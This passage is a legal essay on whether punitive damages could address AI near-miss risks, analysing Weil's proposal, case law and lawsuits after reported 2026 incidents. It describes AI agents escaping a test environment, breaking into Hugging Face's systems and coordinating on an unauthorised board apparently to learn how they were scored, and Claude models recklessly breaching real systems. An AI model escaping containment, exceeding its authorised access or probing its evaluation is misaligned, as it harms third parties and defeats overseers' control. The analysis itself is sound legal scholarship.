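Weil's scheme is meant to deal with judgments too large to collect, but $80 billion may itself be too large. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages. With the values used here, N is $20 billion at an extinction risk of one in four million and $80 trillion at one in a thousand. The scheme therefore works best on risks that are already very small. At larger risks, a developer faces bankruptcy whether its risk is one in a thousand or one in ten.

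Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would at least bring in an insurer with an interest in the developer's precautions. The required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026. He would also divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to a plaintiff who lost $5,000. Finally, he wants lawmakers to announce the new damages before the first case arises, because a penalty that developers do not expect cannot influence how they train their systems. All three proposals would need legislation.

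### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clinical trial in Weil's January 2024 draft was hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some of their safety restrictions removed, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

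METR, an independent evaluator which Weil had suggested as a source of estimates for N, published a brief investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The incident matches Weil's description fairly well. The agents pursued an assigned task by means their makers had forbidden, and the damage was limited. But a court would also have to decide how closely the break-in was connected to a possible catastrophe. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that some security researchers blamed human error in configuring the test environment. If they are right, OpenAI could argue for a low elasticity, because a better configuration would have prevented this attack without making the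 agents any safer. A plaintiff could answer that a catastrophe might begin with exactly this kind of failure to contain a dangerous system.

The same argument would arise over Anthropic's models. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

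### What Hugging Face asked for

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, did not sue OpenAI. TechSpot reported in July that he wanted the company to provide a complete record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

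Delangue was asking for the $100 million as resources for the whole field, so the figure does not measure Hugging Face's loss. He regarded the attack as a problem for the industry rather than one company's failure. TechSpot did not report what the attack cost Hugging Face, but the company must have spent something to contain the break-in and to review more than 17,000 actions by the agents, which it did with an AI model on its own computers. Those expenses would be the natural starting point for compensatory damages and for CP in Weil's formula.

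### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first lawsuit over the break-in came from a group that the agents had not attacked. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argued that OpenAI's practices had diverted work and resources to responding to the incident. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. OpenAI said the suit was without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

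LASST relies mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private plaintiffs can win injunctions and restitution but not damages. But its allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness" would matter in a suit for punitive damages. A state law signed in 2025 would prevent OpenAI from escaping liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own.

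California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs over the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment, and that the company has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta connects these incidents to a larger danger by quoting current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

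If Bonta can prove his claims, Weil's concession about malice and recklessness matters less in this case than in the clinical trial, where Weil imagined a company that trusted its system. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That would be much closer to the conduct of the motel that rented out rooms it knew had bedbugs.

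OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri's view that the state appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures support his point that other labs have the problem too, though that would not excuse a company that knew about the danger.

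Bonta is seeking penalties, not damages. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. Boone adds that he wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. The size of the penalties depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe at least $200,000 if each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, or at least $42.5 million if each of the 17,000 actions that Hugging Face reviewed is one.

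Most of the many other lawsuits against OpenAI concern a different kind of harm. Boone counted at least eight states that had sued over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice. Families of users who died could claim substantial compensation, so they would not need an exception for small losses.

Neither LASST nor California is asking for compensatory or punitive damages over the break-in. Weil's formula would produce no award in either case, because CP is zero without compensatory damages. The most likely plaintiffs in a damages suit are Hugging Face and the other organisations whose systems the agents entered. OpenAI told reporters that it has notified the organisations affected, so any that lost money should know whom to sue.

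## Whether an AI near-miss fits the exception

Weil does not rely on the higher-ratio exception, because he thinks his damages need a change in the law. A company harmed by an AI agent may not want to wait for that change. Its lawyer could argue that the developer behaved egregiously, that the loss was small and that the injury was hard to detect. The lawyer would then argue that a court may go as far above nine to one as the danger requires, and that danger to the public counts. An award like Weil's $800 million on a $5,000 loss depends on nearly all of these points, and it requires a legal claim that allows punitive damages in the first place.

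### Whether the company has a claim

The Jacques could win $100,000 in punitive damages on top of $1 in nominal damages because any uninvited entry onto land is a wrong, even if it does no harm. A computer is a chattel, or movable property, and someone who interferes with another person's chattel usually owes nothing unless the interference causes actual harm.

The California Supreme Court applied that rule to computers in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company's employment practices to as many as 35,000 employees over 21 months. Intel told him to stop and tried to block the messages, but he got around its filters. A trial judge ordered him to stop, but the court reversed by four votes to three because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. The majority did not count the time employees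 spent reading the emails as such harm. It also thought it circular to treat the cost of blocking the messages as the harm that made them wrongful, and it declined to extend the stricter rule for land to computers.

In California, the developer of an AI agent that read a company's files and left would therefore not owe the company even $1 for trespass to chattels. Putting a server out of action for a day probably would create liability. The case is less clear if the company pays a consultant to find out whether the agent changed anything. The developer could compare the bill to Intel's blocking costs, and the company could answer that it had to stop using its computers until it knew they were safe.

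Two computer-crime statutes offer other claims. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. It provides for compensation and court orders but not punitive damages, so no question of ratio can arise under it. California's statute, section 502 of its Penal Code, is more useful because it has no minimum loss. It also covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered a system and lets a judge award lawyers' fees. A victim can win punitive damages for a wilful violation by proving oppression, fraud or malice with clear and convincing evidence.

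Most offences under section 502 require someone to have acted knowingly, and a developer may say it did not know its agent had accessed anyone's computer. A 2025 California law stops developers from blaming an AI system for acting on its own, but that would not prove that anyone at the company knew about the access. To win punitive damages from a corporation in California, a plaintiff also has to show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally to blame or approved the conduct.

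Without proof of knowledge, the company may have to sue for negligence, and courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen developers' duty of care to cover such losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He would also let a jury hear these cases without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A break-in fits his description well, but his proposal would help the company recover only its costs, since ordinary negligence does not support punitive damages.

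### People who were only endangered

Everyone else the AI system put at risk has a weaker position than the company. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other suspects. It sent these alerts to businesses in 1,853 cases and kept the rest in its own files. A jury awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The Court ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

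The people whose alerts stayed in TransUnion's files argued that the company might have sent those alerts out. The law blog post *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* says the majority compared the case with defamation, in which damages depend on publication. *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, quotes Justice Kavanaugh's distinction between remedies. Someone facing a future harm that is "sufficiently imminent and substantial" may ask a court to prevent it, but may not be able to claim damages for the risk alone.

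People who survived a near-miss unharmed therefore cannot win damages for it in federal court. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, although few torts compensate people for a danger that has passed. *TransUnion* does not bar a suit by the company with the consultant's bill, because the bill is a real loss. So a plaintiff with a small injury of its own will have to seek any punitive award for endangering everyone.

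### What the developer knew

Industry leaders' own statements give some support to the claim that a developer acted egregiously. Weil points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A plaintiff could argue that a company consciously disregarded the danger if its chief executive believed this and it released a badly contained agent anyway.

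General awareness of danger does not prove much, however. Every carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but a jury would want to know whether it ignored a particular defect. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly held in *Campbell* that even evidence of deliberate wrongdoing must be connected to the harm the plaintiff suffered. A statement about AI in general does little to explain why one agent got out of one test environment. The signers also warned the public, which is the opposite of what the motel did.

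A claim for punitive damages based on ordinary carelessness would fail under *Campbell* as well as under California law. Suppose a technician forgets to disconnect a test environment from the internet and an agent breaks into a business. The harm is financial, nobody's health is at risk, and the mistake is accidental and the first of its kind. The victim might be financially vulnerable, but Kennedy wrote that one sign of reprehensibility may not be enough to sustain an award. The U.S. Supreme Court also gave BMW credit for following the strictest disclosure law then in force and for not persisting after a court had ruled against it. A developer that followed its published safety policy and ran the usual tests could make a similar argument.

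The developer would look much more like the motel if a manager had continued the test after agents escaped from the same environment, or after an engineer reported in writing that they would. Earlier escapes would also count as repeated misconduct. Kennedy refused to treat State Farm as a repeat offender because its other acts were unlike the one that hurt the Campbells, but one escape from a test environment closely resembles the next. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs therefore matters more to a punitive damages claim than anything its executives have signed.

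An agent's own behaviour is a less reliable basis. If the agent lied to get a password, a plaintiff might call that deceit, which is one of the five signs. But California punishes a corporation for the state of mind of its senior people, who may not have known about the lie.

### A small loss

The second premise is the easiest to meet, since a $3,000 bill is well below the roughly $12,000 at which high ratios start to become rare. But many incidents that are better evidence of the danger than a minor intrusion are less likely to qualify for a high ratio, because they cause larger losses. Hugging Face's bill for dealing with the break-in was probably much larger than $12,000, and a patient whom an AI system deceived into taking a dangerous drug could have hospital bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

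The loss may also stop being small if victims combine their claims. If an agent entered 200 businesses and each business spent $3,000, in a class action they would seek $600,000 in compensation, and a court that followed *Exxon* would measure the punitive award against that sum.

Posner's reasoning gives some support to a larger award for a near-miss, even though he said his reasons "fade" in cases of billion-dollar harm. He was assuming that the victims would sue and the defendant would pay, which would not hold if a catastrophe killed the victims or bankrupted the developer.

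### A hidden injury

If an AI agent copied a company's files and erased the evidence, or a developer found out about a break-in and told nobody, the victim's injury would be hard to detect, and a court could reasonably apply the exception. The separate ground for harm that is hard to value would help a deceived patient but not a company, because a company cannot feel distress.

The possible catastrophe, by contrast, has not happened, so it is not a harm that went undetected. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that punitive damages typically address harm the defendant has already done, most of which will not lead to successful lawsuits.

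Economists reply that a company that cares only about money has the same incentives whether it escapes payment through secrecy or through bankruptcy. If an AI system killed everyone, the harm at $10 million a life would be $80 quadrillion, and a developer with $50 billion could pay one part in 1.6 million of that. If the developer cared only about money, it would take no more care than if it could pay the full amount but expected to be caught only once in 1.6 million times.

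This is sound economics, but it does not show which award a court should multiply. The detection multiplier works only where the wrongs that escape liability resemble the one in court, and no court will hear a lawsuit over an actual extinction. Weil therefore has to attach the extra damages to another injury, such as the intrusion, for which the developer has been caught and can pay. If the developer was certain to pay for the intrusion, the detection formula would not increase the damages for it.

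Souter's wording in *Exxon* leaves room for a narrower argument, because he wrote of hard-to-detect "wrongdoing" rather than injury. A developer that hides test results showing that its agents are dangerous has arguably committed wrongdoing that outsiders cannot easily detect, even if no disaster follows. A court that accepted this argument would have a reason to exceed a nine-to-one ratio, though Souter gave no method for deciding by how much.

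### Eight hundred million dollars

Weil's example has a ratio of 160,000 to 1, between the 125,000 to 1 in *Abner* and the 300,000 to 1 in *ASARCO*. But those plaintiffs had only a dollar in nominal damages, and their awards of $125,000 and $300,000 were within a limit set by Congress. Among plaintiffs who proved an actual loss, the highest final ratio in the table of awards was 2,173 to 1, which Felix Kemp received for a loss of only $115.05 on his telephone bill. The same ratio on $5,000 would give $10.9 million.

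The dollar comparison is worse for the plaintiff. The largest award in the table that rested on the exception was Romanski's $600,000, and $800 million is more than 1,300 times that. It is also more than the $507.5 million in punitive damages against Exxon for the Alaskan oil spill. At a nine-to-one ratio, a plaintiff would need about $89 million in compensatory damages to reach $800 million.

Comparable penalties are also far smaller. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI models, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents, carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, one eight-hundredth of Weil's figure. That law is the closest thing to a legislative judgment about this kind of danger.

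A supporter of the award could answer that neither Stevens nor Kennedy set an upper limit for the exception. Weil also replies to the objection that the risk is impossible to estimate. In his LawAI commentary, he calls the estimate a "formidable epistemic challenge" but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on one, whether or not its authors admit it.

He is right about that, but the timing of the estimate matters. A regulator can announce a rule or an insurance premium in advance, and a developer that thinks it is too high can change its plans. A jury would announce its figure after the break-in, and a tenfold disagreement between experts could turn $800 million into $8 billion. In *Gore*, the Court rejected a $2 million award for lack of fair notice.

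### Danger to the public

The remaining premise is that a court may count the risk to people outside the case. Under *Williams*, a jury may treat that risk as evidence of how blameworthy the defendant was, but may not punish the defendant directly for injuring those people.

The prohibition may not cover a near-miss. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote of harms that a defendant "is alleged to have visited on nonparties", and a catastrophe that never happened harmed no one. A lawyer could therefore argue that Weil's formula punishes the developer for creating a risk, which *Williams* allows, and not for injuring strangers.

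Breyer's worry about guesswork points the other way, because jurors would even have to guess whether the hypothetical victims would ever exist. The formula also uses the danger for more than judging blame. Its arithmetic is hard to distinguish from the calculation the widow's lawyer invited the Oregon jury to make, except that the smokers he counted were real.

Weil's formula does avoid the repeated punishment that worried Kennedy in *Campbell*, because the plaintiffs divide a single total between them.

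A further limit is the ruling in *Gore* that a state's penalties must rest on its interest in protecting its own consumers and economy, not those of the whole nation. The $80 billion in Weil's example covers the whole world. Oregon has about 4 million people, or one in 2,000 of the world's population. If an Oregon court counted only them, the plaintiff's $800 million would shrink to $400,000, which is within the range that courts have allowed. California might claim a wider interest in companies that train their models there, because it would be policing conduct within its own borders.

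The U.S. Supreme Court has not said how much a danger to the public can add to an award when a jury uses it only to judge blame. Colby (2008) asked whether letting juries use it this way might defeat the rule in *Williams* against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The results so far suggest that it will not. Simon and the bedbug victims each had a $5,000 loss, and the punitive award to each victim of the motel that endangered its guests was $136,000 more than the award against the seller who deceived Simon.

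### One intrusion, four versions

Suppose a developer in California is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent gets onto the internet, enters the accounting server of a small firm, reads some files and leaves. The firm pays a consultant $3,000 to check its system. Each row of the table below adds a fact to the row before it. The sums are estimates based on the earlier cases, not predictions about any actual lawsuit.

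| Facts | Compensation | Plausible punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| A technician left a connection open, and the developer told the firm the next day | $3,000, if the firm has a claim | None |
| Engineers had twice warned that agents could escape, and a vice-president continued the test | $3,000 | $27,000 to $112,000 |
| The vice-president also had the logs deleted and told nobody | $3,000 | $112,000 to $600,000 |
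| The agent also destroyed records worth $3 million to the firm | $3 million | $3 million to $27 million |

In the first version, the developer was careless but honest afterward. The firm may struggle to recover even its $3,000. It cannot get punitive damages under federal or California law, even if the incident alarms AI researchers.

The warnings make punitive damages possible, because a senior manager knew of the danger and accepted it. That is conscious disregard, which counts as malice in California if the conduct is also despicable. The firm still has to prove he knew the agents would enter other people's computers, not just that they might misbehave. If it succeeds, the small loss gives a court a reason to exceed nine to one. The higher figure in the table uses the ratio from *Mathias*, which may be generous, since the guests there suffered physical injuries and this firm lost only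 money. If the engineers had also warned that an escape could endanger the public, the jury could consider that, which might move the award towards the higher figure.

Concealment adds deceit and makes the injury hard to detect. Suppose the agents entered 200 firms and only this one found out, through a former employee. The detection multiplier puts total liability at 200 times $3,000, or $600,000, of which $597,000 is punitive. That punitive award is almost the same as Romanski's. The developer would object that the other 199 firms are not parties to the case. It might also argue that the cover-up did not cause the $3,000 loss, but a court would probably treat the cover-up as part of the same conduct, as Posner did with the motel clerks who called the bedbugs ticks.

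The first ground of the exception no longer applies to the $3 million loss, because compensation is substantial. A court that follows Kennedy's 1-to-1 remark would stop at $3 million in punitive damages, and one that follows Utah's example would allow up to nine times the loss, or $27 million. The injury is still hard to detect, but courts have seldom allowed double-digit ratios on losses of this size. The developer's conduct is the same as in the third version, but the maximum rises from $600,000 to $27 million because the agent happened to delete something valuable. Even that maximum is about one-thirtieth of Weil's $800 million.

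### Harm the plaintiff escaped

A plaintiff can also ask the court to measure the award against potential harm as well as actual harm. In *TXO*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted the millions that the victims would have lost if the scheme over oil and gas royalties had succeeded. If the agent had been about to delete the small firm's $3 million of records when someone stopped it, the firm could argue for a limit of up to $27 million without relying on the exception. But the potential harm must be to the plaintiff, and in California the defendant must have intended it or it must have been reasonably likely. This argument therefore covers a near-miss for the firm but adds very little for a near-miss for humanity. An extinction would have killed the firm's owner too, but at $10 million a life and odds of one in a million, the expected harm to the owner is $10.

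### The risk of discouraging investigation

The first two versions of the intrusion differ by two written warnings. The warnings make the developer liable for at least $27,000 more, so its lawyers might prefer that engineers not write them. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a general problem with tort liability for AI. He expects such liability to discourage developers from investigating the risks of their systems and from disclosing what they find. That would be especially harmful because, for now, society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. He concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

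The objection applies to all liability that depends on knowledge, but it is strongest against very large punitive awards. Under Weil's formula, a test that revealed a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction could raise a developer's bill tenfold. Weil would also hold developers liable for risks they should have known about, so a company could not save money by refusing to test. That is a good answer in principle, but a plaintiff would have to show what the test would have found, and only the developer may have the system needed to run it.

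Similar arithmetic applies to concealing an incident. Suppose a developer that had ignored warnings would owe the small firm $114,600, including compensation, if it admitted the break-in, and $600,000 if it hid the break-in and the firm found out. Concealment would then save money on average if the chance of discovery were below about 19 percent. A court could lower that threshold by raising the award for concealment, which is one of the better arguments for a high ratio in the third version of the case. Raising the award for the underlying intrusion would instead encourage concealment, because admitting the incident would cost more.

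Ramakrishnan's claim is a prediction, not a measurement. The verdict in Gore's case prompted BMW to disclose every repair, which is some evidence that punitive damages can lead companies to disclose more. But BMW already had the repair bills, whereas an AI developer first has to decide whether to look for the problem.

### Damages for the other victims

Catherine Sharkey defended Posner's approach to the press in 2003 and published a different solution to undercounted harm the same year. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, Sharkey (2003) observed that juries were using punitive damages partly to make companies pay for harm to people who had not sued, but the one plaintiff who sued kept the money. She proposed recognising this part of the award as compensation. The defendant would pay the plaintiff for its own loss and also pay "societal" damages for others it had directly harmed. Eight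 states already required winners to give part of their punitive damages to a public fund, and she used Iowa's statute as one model for distributing the money.

Sharkey read *Campbell* as mainly limiting a state's power to punish conduct elsewhere, and thought that counting harm within one state might still be constitutional. Four years later, *Williams* made that view harder to defend. But Sharkey's damages are not meant as punishment, and Colby argued that *Williams* does not prevent a state from imposing non-punitive damages to make a defendant bear the full cost of its conduct. *‘Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,’ by Catherine M. Sharkey*, a summary from the law and economics centre ICLE, describes her distinction between such compensation and "anti-social penalties", which do punish. By 2021 she was proposing societal damages funds, which a statute, a court or a settlement could create.

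Her proposal suits the 200 intrusions well. The other 199 firms lost a total of $597,000, and a fund could pay each one instead of giving the whole sum to the firm that found out. The fund might also cover more diffuse harm, such as the time other businesses spent checking their systems after news of the break-in.

Sharkey's damages compensate "real and identifiable" losses and therefore do not suit an unrealised catastrophe. Nobody has lost anything in an extinction that did not occur, so a fund would have no one to pay. Weil's proposed AI safety fund would instead spend the money on preventing future harm. That may well be worthwhile, but he would need a different justification for collecting the money.

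### The gunman and the glasses

People who favour larger awards can concede most of these points and still object to the result. Nobody would think that the gunman in *TXO* should pay only $90 in punitive damages because his shots into a crowd broke only a $10 pair of glasses. A near-miss is about as clear an example as there is of what Stevens described, an egregious act that causes a small loss. A developer that recklessly risked a disaster but caused only $3,000 in damage would owe at most $27,000 in punitive damages under a nine-to-one limit, which would not affect the plans of a company that spends billions of dollars a year.

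This is a strong argument for exceeding a nine-to-one ratio, but it supports an award of hundreds of thousands of dollars more readily than one of hundreds of millions. A jury would punish the man for firing the gun without counting the crowd, putting a price on each life or estimating the chance of hitting someone.

A legislature could do that arithmetic in advance. A statute could set the amount owed for particular kinds of AI incident, much as Congress capped the award in *ASARCO*, with higher amounts for models that had shown more dangerous abilities in tests. Developers would then have notice, and jurors would not have to guess at harm to people outside the case. A federal statute could also reach beyond one state's residents, since the justices accepted in *Gore* that Congress may make policy for the entire nation.

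A court could still find the charges excessive, and they would also have drawbacks. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) warns that strict rules in one country may push AI development to others, where the first country's courts would have trouble collecting. He thinks his version of punitive damages is more likely to come from legislation than from litigation. Courts might treat advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity without changing the law for anyone else, but he sees no way for them to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness only for AI. If they dropped it, a careless driver or shopkeeper could owe punitive damages too.
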